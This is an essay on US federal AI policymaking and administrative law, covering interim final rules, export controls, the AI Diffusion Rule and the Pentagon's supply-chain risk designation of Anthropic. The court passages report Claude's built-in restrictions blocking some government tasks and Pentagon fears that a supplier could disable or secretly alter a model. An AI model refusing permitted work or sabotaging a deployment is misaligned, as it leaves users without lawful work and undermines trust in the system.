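A decision fails in court only if somebody sues, the government loses, and the government then can't restore the policy. Its chance of surviving is therefore:

**Survival = 1 − (chance of a suit × chance of losing it × chance that repair fails)**

Dimenstein and colleagues' data supply the first two chances for major rules. Suppose every defeat was final, even a partial one, and that undecided suits would turn out like decided ones. Then survival would have been:

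| Major rules | Chance of a suit | Chance of losing at least in part | Survival if no repair succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, 1996 to January 2021 | 21% | 51% | 89% |
| First Trump administration | 28% | 69% | 81% |
| EPA, mixed results as losses | 76% | 64% | 51% |
| EPA, credit for mixed results | 76% | 38% | 71% |

The actual survival rate was higher, because agencies repaired some of these rules. Even an administration with a very poor record in court kept most of its major rules, at least until the next election.

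For a single decision, it helps to separate a loss over authority from a loss over procedure alone, because the second is easier to repair. The next table illustrates the method with invented figures. In this example, there is an 80 per cent chance of a suit over an AI reporting rule, and repair fails 90 per cent of the time after a loss over authority and 30 per cent after a loss over procedure alone.

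| Version of the rule | Chance of losing over authority, if sued | Chance of losing over procedure alone, if sued | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, doubtful statute | 20% | 30% | 78% |
| Full procedure, doubtful statute | 20% | 10% | 83% |
| Shortcut, clear statute | 5% | 30% | 89% |
| Full procedure, clear statute | 5% | 10% | 94% |

The first line comes from 1 − 0.8 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3). By these estimates, full procedure adds about 5 percentage points and a clearer statute adds about 11, so an official with limited time should start with the statute.

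Procedure becomes more important than a clear statute if officials cannot repair a decision in time for it to be useful, because every loss is then final. An example would be a 90-day hold on a new model that a court blocks in the first week. With a doubtful statute, a decision made by the shortcut survives 60 per cent of the time and one made by full procedure 76 per cent, a gain of 16 points. A clearer statute would add only 12 points to the shortcut. Procedure therefore matters most for urgent decisions, when officials are most tempted to skip it.

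The three chances also affect one another. Companies are more likely to sue when they expect to win, so a procedural shortcut may raise both the chance of a suit and the chance that the government loses it. If following full procedure cut the chance of a suit from 80 to 60 per cent, the chance that a decision based on a doubtful statute survives would rise from 83 to 87 per cent.

The formula accounts only for the risk that a court overturns the rule. If a rule has an 83 per cent chance of surviving in court and a 50 per cent chance of being kept by the next president, it has about a 42 per cent chance of lasting.

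## US federal AI policy made without prior public comment

Federal agencies often skip public comment. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, of the final rules that agencies issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. About 31 per cent had not gone through notice and comment. That isn't obviously more than usual, since the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 35 per cent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 had also skipped it. The purpose of the recent rules looks newer. Most of Hart-Curran and Kranz's examples relax or postpone a duty, and many took effect before a judge could review them.

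Whether skipping prior public comment makes a rule vulnerable in court depends a good deal on timing, which largely explains why two court decisions from 2026 came out differently.

### A rule blocked the day before it took effect

When an immigration judge orders someone to leave the country, that person can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department. In February 2026 the department's Executive Office for Immigration Review issued an interim final rule, *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), that cut the deadline for most appeals from 30 days to 10. Under the rule, the Board would dismiss each appeal unless a majority of its members voted within ten days to hear it, even though people were filing roughly 400 appeals a day.

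The department argued that the rule dealt only with its own procedure and that it involved foreign affairs. It did not claim an emergency. Five legal and social service groups sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and won most of what they wanted in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). The judge reasoned that a rule under which nearly everyone loses automatically does more than set internal procedure. He noted that the department had taken comments on a milder version in 2020 and received 1,284 in 30 days.

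Because the dispute over comments depended on the text of the rule, the judge could issue a final decision instead of a temporary order. He cancelled the short deadline and the automatic dismissals. He left in place some parts that might be procedural, such as having both sides file briefs at the same time. Five days later, EOIR reminded its judges that people still had 30 days to appeal, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

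The department lost quickly in part because it had given a month's warning. It published the rule on 6 February, to take effect on 9 March. The challengers sued in the meantime, and the judge ruled on 8 March. Unfortunately, an agency that wanted to avoid this result could put its next rule into force immediately.

### A final rule that arrives before the judgment

The EPA's rule delaying steel-mill deadlines until April 2027 took effect immediately in July 2025, so the environmental groups that challenged it had no time to do so beforehand. The EPA claimed good cause for skipping prior comment, saying the old deadlines were close and the mills could not meet them. On 28 July the groups asked the court to cancel or pause the rule, but it stayed in force. The EPA issued the final rule in December, after the groups had filed their opening brief, and kept the new dates.

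In *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Rao (2026) explained for the D.C. Circuit that the dispute over comments had ended because the EPA had since taken public comments, which is the usual remedy for skipping them. Cancelling the interim rule would not have brought back the old deadlines, because the final rule had replaced them too.

A judgment in July 2026 could not make the mills cut their emissions in the autumn of 2025, so the EPA kept the benefit of five months' delay under a rule that may have been unlawful. In the survival formula, the EPA had reduced the chance that repair would fail to almost zero by repairing the rule before anyone ruled on the defect.

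This doesn't always work. The final rule must still be justified on its merits, and the court examined the EPA's technical reasons for extending most of the deadlines before it upheld the extensions. In 2018 the same court had cancelled a 20-month delay of another rule because the EPA's only reason was that it wanted time to reconsider. Judges can also act early, as in *Amica*.

The method also works better for lifting a duty than for imposing one. Suppose the Commerce Department required AI reports by interim rule in July and fined a developer for missing one in August. A final rule in December would not settle whether the developer had owed the August report. The developer would still benefit from a ruling, so its case would probably not be moot.

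The EPA used the same method to postpone limits on methane from oil and gas sites. It issued an interim rule in July 2025 and a final rule in December. The court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot, so opponents had to start again with the final rule, which ELPC, an environmental group in the case, describes as nearly identical. ELPC and its partners filed their opening brief against the final rule on 3 June 2026, ten months after the delay began.

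### The 2023 order and its reporting rule

President Biden's main AI policy, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, did not require public comment. Among other things, it directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from the developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Prior public consultation would not have removed his power to do so.

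The department's proposal to make the reports a regular duty did go through a comment period, which closed on 11 October 2024, but developers had nothing to challenge while the rule was pending. By then it was too late to finish the rule before the inauguration on 20 January 2025 on anything like a normal timetable. Even if staff had needed no time to read the comments, a full 90-day White House review and the usual 30-day wait would have meant the rule took effect on 8 February 2025 at the earliest.

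The bureau took more than ten months after the order to publish this proposed rule, and then allowed 30 days for comments. Critics of procedure could fairly point out that the government asked for comments first and that the rule never took effect, but the comment period was a small part of the delay. If the bureau had published the proposal in March 2024, it could have kept the comment period and still had a good chance of finishing before the election.

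### Why export controls are different

The next AI measure rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president power to control exports of sensitive technology, mostly through the Commerce Department. A section of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything the department does under that act from the APA's rules on notice, comment and hearings, and from lawsuits under the APA, including those over arbitrary reasoning.

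The Commerce Department can limit chip exports without taking public comment, and a chipmaker can't then use *State Farm* to argue that the department ignored evidence. The chipmaker can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but those cases are much harder to win. This limit on court review matters more than the exemption from public comment, because an ordinary agency that skips comment for a good reason still has to defend its reasoning in court.

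The previous export control law had a similar exemption, but in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* Congress also stated its intent that the public should have a meaningful chance to comment on new controls before they took effect, "to the extent practicable". The corresponding section of the 2018 act has no such statement. It does require the president to give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the export regulations, with an explanation, so some members of Congress should learn of a new control before the industry does.

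The exemption also covers repeals. A department can repeal a control without taking public comments or giving reasons, just as it can impose one, and the people who wanted the control can't sue under the APA either.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted comments until 15 May, the day companies had to start complying, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). The official record shows 67 comments (BIS, 2025). They can't have had much influence, because the Biden administration adopted the rule before receiving any and the next administration abandoned it two days before the comment deadline.

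The Trump administration moved to rescind the Biden-era AI export control rule by press release. In the web version, the Commerce Department "announced" that it was rescinding the rule, while in the PDF it had "initiated" a rescission. The PDF's wording was the accurate one. The department stopped enforcing the rule but left the text in the Code of Federal Regulations and promised a replacement "in the future", as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported.

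A year later, GAO criticized this in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision that Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested. The decision applied the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires agencies to send every new rule to Congress before it takes effect and gives Congress a fast way to cancel it. The export control exemption doesn't apply to this law. The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun a process and was meanwhile using its discretion over enforcement. GAO agreed that the rescission was not yet final, but found that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule, because it suspended everyone's licensing duties and was not a step towards any other action.

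GAO contrasted the decision to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule with a 2018 Justice Department memo that told prosecutors to pursue everyone who entered the country illegally. The memo changed how often the government enforced the law but not people's legal duties, while stopping all enforcement of the rule removed those duties in practice. The distinction is sensible, and it makes somewhat more concrete Bagley's worry that a government can weaken a rule without formally repealing it. But GAO works for Congress and can't give departments orders. The bureau had not sent the press release to Congress, and the rule remained unenforced.

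The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters in 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that they should keep checking transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case under the export control act, longer than a presidential term. A company that shipped chips in reliance on the press release would have a decent defence, but it couldn't be sure that a later administration would accept it.

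The bureau formally repealed the rule in November 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter for investors, reports that the same document set new limits on chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes that document as another interim final rule, filed on 16 November and effective three days later. The new rule restores the earlier licence requirements for China and other listed countries. It also adds requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for companies based in the United States, and covers foreign data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.

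The department could legally have repealed the old rule on any day after May 2025 by publishing a notice. The repeal took 18 months, though no comment period delayed it. In February 2026, the department sent a draft rule on worldwide chip exports to the White House for review, then withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule*. The delay probably came from deciding what should replace the old rule. Officials can repeal a rule quickly when there are no procedural requirements, but they still have to agree on a policy.

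The November rule is also unusual in that, according to BIS (2026), it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House's security staff. In an ordinary APA suit, a challenger might ask whether the Commerce Department had used its own judgment at all, but the exemption makes that question very hard to raise in court.

### The December 2025 order

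On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. Like the 2023 order, it could be issued without public comment. The order can't override state law by itself, because only the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal rule can do that. It therefore assigned tasks to several agencies, and those tasks have very different procedural requirements.

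- **The Justice Department** was to set up a task force to sue states. Lawsuits such as the one over Colorado's AI Act need no comment period, but the government must persuade a judge.
- **The Commerce Department** was to list the state laws it thought most burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The APA's exception for grants means it can probably set such conditions without comments, though it still needs authority from the statute that provides the money.
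- **The Federal Trade Commission** was to issue a policy statement on how its existing law applies to AI and when that law overrides a state's. Such statements need no comments.
- **The Federal Communications Commission**, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

The last of these could bind AI developers directly, and it is the one that would clearly need notice and comment. Even with a perfect comment process, the commission would still have the harder problem of finding a statute that gives it power over AI models. In Davis Noll's count, agencies lost over authority more than four times as often as over missing comments, and that pattern seems likely to hold here.

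The faster routes carry less legal force. A policy statement may worry a state legislature, but it doesn't bind judges, and the next commission can withdraw it as easily as this one can issue it. The next president can also revoke the order, though a court judgment against a state law would survive the revocation.

### Surviving a court and surviving an election

| Measure | Public comment | Exposure to an APA suit | Outcome |
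|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | None required | Only through agencies' actions under it | Revoked, January 2025 |
| Reporting rule, September 2024 | 30 days, before any final rule | None until final | Unfinished when the order behind it ended |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Only after taking effect | Almost none | Unenforced from May 2025, repealed in November 2026 |
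| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | None required | Only through agencies' actions under it | Works through lawsuits, grant conditions and agency proceedings |
| Chip export rule, November 2026 | None before taking effect | Almost none | In force since 19 November 2026 |

A change of president, not a court, stopped the first three measures. But the government had mostly chosen forms of decision that are very hard to challenge under the APA, and the one that people could eventually have challenged never became final. These cases are therefore weak evidence that an ordinary AI rule could safely skip comment. *Amica* is better evidence, and it suggests that such a rule would be at real risk of being stopped if a judge reached it in time.

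Taking public comments before issuing the AI Diffusion Rule would not have protected it from the change of administration. On the 270-day timetable, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have needed a complete draft by April 2024 to finish by January 2025. If it had started any later, President Trump would have inherited a proposal, which an agency can simply drop. If it had finished on time, the new administration could still have repealed the rule without taking comments or giving reasons, because the export control exemption would still have applied. A detailed rulemaking record protects a rule only where the law requires the agency to respond to that record.

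The reporting rule might have gained more from being finished. It rested on the Defense Production Act, so the exemption for export controls would not have helped a department that wanted to repeal it. The department would have had to propose and explain the repeal, which usually takes months. It could have stopped enforcing the rule in the meantime, and a safety group would have struggled to show the injury it needed to sue. Finishing the rule late was also risky. A new Congress can use the Congressional Review Act to cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration, and, as Pillsbury explains, the agency then may not issue another in "substantially the same form". A rushed final rule could therefore have left later supporters of AI reporting worse off than the abandoned proposal did.

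Comments might have improved these decisions more than they would have helped them survive. In January 2025 the bureau issued a separate rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, after the discovery that the Chinese company Huawei had used a front company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. The rule made foundries presume that such chips needed an export licence unless the foundries had carried out certain checks. It relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. According to a letter from Warren in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration* (2026), the department reopened the gap the foundry rule was meant to close when it stopped enforcing that requirement.

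Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and an opponent of the administration, so her account is not neutral. But the November 2026 rule also tightened the requirements for foundries, which fits her claim that there was a problem to fix. She wrote that outside experts had raised this problem. Even a two-week comment period before the May 2025 announcement would have let them raise it before the department acted, and the department could have kept the licence requirement for foundries while dropping the rest.

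Like the rule it replaced, the November rule could be replaced suddenly. It took effect three days after it was filed, and a president who takes office in January 2029 could replace it just as fast. The rule determines which chips a company building a data centre in Malaysia can buy. That company has to plan for several years of operation, and it would have almost no way to challenge a change under the APA.

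## The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the federal government declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a danger to military computer systems, and heard the company's side only afterwards. Unlike export controls, which apply to every company that ships the controlled chips, this action applied to a single AI developer. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company on 27 August, and about four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. The cases share most of their facts but rest on different statutes, so comparing them helps show what process an AI company can count on when officials cite national security.

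### Two limits on how the military could use Claude

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin described the Pentagon's earlier good relationship with Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

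Anthropic restricted Claude in two ways, and the courts later gave them different weight. It trained the model to decline some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. It also required customers to agree to a usage policy. The military's version of the policy permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and fire without a person's approval. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the military version of Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

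In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI can do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. When they met on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the military.

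Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while compelling supply implies that the Pentagon needs it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

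### Two posts, then the paperwork

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, President Trump used his social media site to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He called the decision "final" and said that, effective immediately, nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

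On Monday 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed the formal justification, a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Anthropic received notice that the exclusion was already in effect and that the company had 30 days to appeal. That day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

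The notice did not include the determination. According to Anthropic's brief, which Courthouse News (2026) published, the company received one of the determinations on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

### What the two statutes require

Hegseth relied on two laws. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Congress passed Section 3252 of Title 10 after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified military networks. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too.

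| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage covered information technology, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the types of purchasing action the agency may take |
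| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute | Before the determination, with a chance to respond |
| What urgency excuses | Nothing to excuse, since the supplier gets no notice | The agency may "temporarily delay" notice, but must give it as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem |
| Where to sue | An ordinary federal court, with a possible bar if the government restricts disclosure | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

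Section 3252 relies on checks inside the government instead of a hearing. The secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials and explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they were inadequate. The Pentagon's regulations also require a joint recommendation from specified officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Lin thought Congress did not require a hearing because it expected the targets to be foreign agents and terrorists, who mostly have no due process rights.

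Neither law lets the secretary forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier. The government conceded in California that this part of Hegseth's post had no statutory basis, but he never withdrew it.

### Opposite results in the spring

Challenges under Section 4713 go to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to file two suits, both on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation while she considered the case. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

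Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The court refused on 8 April, but NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges as saying that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what sort of urgency justifies "truncated statutory procedures". They based their refusal on what was at stake for each side. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict.

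The court agreed to hear the case quickly. In the meantime, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under one statute, although Lin had blocked it from doing so under the other.

### The right to answer before the penalty

Lin's final judgment of 27 August went further than the injunction. On due process, she found that Anthropic had a protected interest under the "stigma-plus" test, which requires both a damaged reputation and the loss of some legal right. Hegseth had officially labelled the company a risk to national security, and it had lost its right to be considered for federal work.

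She drew on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. That court found a similar protected interest where the Pentagon had listed a firm as a "Chinese military company".

Lin then applied the *Mathews* balancing test. Anthropic had a lot to lose because it estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government's interest in national security could have been just as strong, so the result depended on whether a hearing would have prevented a mistake and whether there was time for one.

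The main danger Michael described in his memo was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it can't do this. A deployed model doesn't change, and the company can't access it or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to use it. An engineer could have explained this in a two-page letter. During the lawsuit, the government stopped relying on the mid-operation danger and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

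That fear gave the Pentagon no reason to act before hearing from the company, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. Lin held that officials must notify the company, disclose the unclassified material they intend to rely on, and let it reply at least in writing, unless they make a specific showing of urgency. The government said Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards, but Lin answered that a later hearing is enough only if there is a strong reason for skipping the earlier one. The government also pointed out that Section 3252 lets it limit what it discloses, but it had already put the whole administrative record on the court's public docket.

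This requirement is modest, since notice, documents and a written reply might take two weeks, which would fit within even the 60-day version of Amodei's proposed wait.

### Errors the government admitted

The government conceded that the Pentagon had made procedural errors under Section 3252, but argued that they were harmless. Lin identified several:

- Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measures were available, but nothing in the record described any that the Pentagon had considered.
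- He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the required discussion of those measures.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment, although the regulation gives that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had moved the work to his office, but he did not say that anyone had amended the regulation.

The last of these mattered a good deal here. The regulation has an intelligence official judge the danger, but this judgement came from the person negotiating the contract with Anthropic, who had reason to be annoyed with the company and listed its conduct in the negotiations among the grounds for finding a risk.

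The government's lawyers wrote that there was "no doubt" that Hegseth was committed to his course of action. Lin replied that this did not make the errors harmless, because better information might have changed his mind. She also thought Congress's failure to ask questions did not show what it would have done if Hegseth had briefed it properly.

Hegseth seems unlikely to have changed his mind four days after publicly announcing a final decision. But if a court excused the procedural error for that reason, officials would have less need to follow procedure the more stubborn they were. The law avoids this by requiring the government to show that the error made no difference.

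### A memo written after the decision

Michael's memo contained the government's entire rationale. He completed it three days after Trump and Hegseth posted their orders, so it could not have been the reason for either order. Lin held that the memo also could not support the formal designation of 3 March.

The memo's main factual claim was wrong. Its remaining technical concern was that AI models are opaque and a supplier might secretly add something to an update. That concern applied to many technology companies, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Only the claim that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic was specific to the company, and the evidence for it was largely that Anthropic had argued with the Pentagon in public.

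The timing also suggested that Michael had written the memo to justify a decision already made. Officials may start with a preferred answer, and in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) the Supreme Court accepted a decision by an agency that had done so. But that agency had spent six weeks reconsidering the question, while Michael took one business day. On 17 March he swore in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. He did not repeat that claim in his next declaration a week later. His "very close" email is also hard to reconcile with his having just called the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

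All this would probably have been enough for Anthropic to win under arbitrary-and-capricious review. But Lin also held that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under Section 3252, which she read as covering secret sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term.

The finding about the statute affected the remedy. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit had found only a procedural failure, so it sent the listing back to the Pentagon without cancelling it. Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation because the faults went beyond procedure. If the Pentagon had only failed to give notice, Anthropic could have won its case and remained designated.

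### The free speech ruling

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it had acted because of Anthropic's contract position and would have done the same if the company had kept quiet. Lin was not persuaded, because the usage limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

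Under this ruling, a decision made to punish criticism would be unlawful even if the Pentagon had followed every required procedure. The due process ruling doesn't depend on motive, because Anthropic would have been owed a chance to reply even if the Pentagon's fears had been entirely sincere. Michael's memo is relevant to both rulings only because it can show both a weak reason and a bad motive.

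Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected as unsupported its argument that the president had no authority at all to order agencies to stop using its products. She also found that five of the agencies that had begun to comply had taken no final action she could review.

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under Section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

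The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude posed a risk the statute covers, and gave three reasons. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing things the company opposes. Those restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. The Pentagon was also unsure whether the model would perform as needed, because of a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation.

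On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then gave the company a fair chance to contest it. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, but the Pentagon relied on the exception for urgent national security interests. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) had argued that the Pentagon did not follow the statute's process.

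The majority rejected the free speech claim because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

The majority deferred to Hegseth, considering it his responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology and finding that he had not exceeded any limit on his authority. Katsas and Rao had already leaned toward deference at the hearing in May, when they questioned whether the court could second-guess him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

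Judge Karen Henderson, who had spoken of a "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, dissented. Outside critics have focused on how the majority read the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words show that Congress had a different kind of threat in mind. The statutory definition supports this objection, because its broadest phrase, "otherwise manipulate", comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, and judges often read the last item in such a list in light of the others.

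### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's case doesn't depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. A commander planning an operation needs to know beforehand whether the equipment will work. Anthropic trains general values into Claude, and nobody can inspect those values the way an engineer inspects ordinary code. According to Fortune (2026), government lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are too "staggeringly enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate. If a supplier has said that some lawful uses are off limits, and one of its executives then questions a particular operation, the Pentagon can't be sure where the next refusal will come and may find out at a critical moment. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a version of this argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agrees with Lin that citing national security should not end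 judicial review, but thinks she gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

This is a very good reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so and offered to help. It is harder to see why the Pentagon needed a power designed to counter sabotage. The Pentagon argued that ending its own contracts would not stop Claude from coming back through a subcontractor. That is a reasonable concern, but Michael didn't mention it in the memo, and Lin noted that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracting with companies that the government has suspended or debarred. Suspension and debarment give the supplier procedural protections, which the Pentagon avoided by using the other statutes.

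Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and every large model is opaque. Anthropic's best argument is that if those features plus a disagreement over terms make a supplier a security risk, as the Pentagon claims, any AI company that bargains hard is exposed to the same designation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), criticising the uncertainty the ruling creates for contractors.

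### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains much of the disagreement over whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Section 3252 requires an adversary, a term that is hard to apply to a company with a Top Secret clearance. Section 4713 covers "any person" and refers to manipulating a product, where section 3252 refers to subverting it. Built-in restrictions are easier to describe as manipulation than as subversion, so each court could be right about its own statute. But both laws use the words "sabotage" and "maliciously", so the difference in wording doesn't fully settle the matter.

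The differences between the statutes explain much less of why the two courts disagreed about the hearing. Anthropic won on this point under Section 3252, which gives suppliers neither notice nor a chance to reply, and lost under Section 4713, which gives them both. The Constitution sets a minimum that neither law can lower. The D.C. Circuit itself held in 2001 that the State Department had complied with a terrorism statute and still violated due process. Lin's case was broader because it also covered the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which came with no agency process before or after. But she also faulted the formal designation, which Anthropic learned about on the same day and in much the same way as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld.

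The facts before the courts were also similar. The blocked tasks in Lin's record came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute about the overseas operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use while talking to a contractor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Lin looked in these events for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product and found none, while the D.C. Circuit majority looked for a reason to doubt that Claude would work as intended. The California record was somewhat fuller, since it included briefs and a hearing in which the government gave up some of its claims after the D.C. Circuit had heard argument.

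Most of the remaining difference between the two courts comes from how much they deferred to the Pentagon, especially on urgency. Lin wanted evidence that the Pentagon could not wait. The D.C. Circuit majority was more willing to trust Hegseth's judgement, and the war overseas gave it a reason to be careful.

Lin's argument is stronger on this point. If Anthropic had been hostile, a warning might have given it time to do damage, which is a fair reason for acting first. But Hegseth had already warned the company on 24 February, and he then required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction when it asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay. If the Pentagon could keep using Claude until late August, it could have waited until mid-March for a letter.

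The majority's result is easier to defend on the ground that Anthropic already knew what the dispute was about. It had exchanged emails with Michael for three months and met Hegseth in person, so a formal notice might have added little. Lin replied that Anthropic knew the Pentagon disliked its contract terms but didn't know that officials thought the company could switch Claude off remotely, which was the mistake it could most easily have corrected.

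### Waiting for the full court

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three-judge panel, or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. It argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and response Congress required, and that the ruling gave him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and other former security officials backed the request, and a group of Catholic theologians backed it on moral grounds, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

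The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected it to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's judgment make a rehearing more likely than usual.

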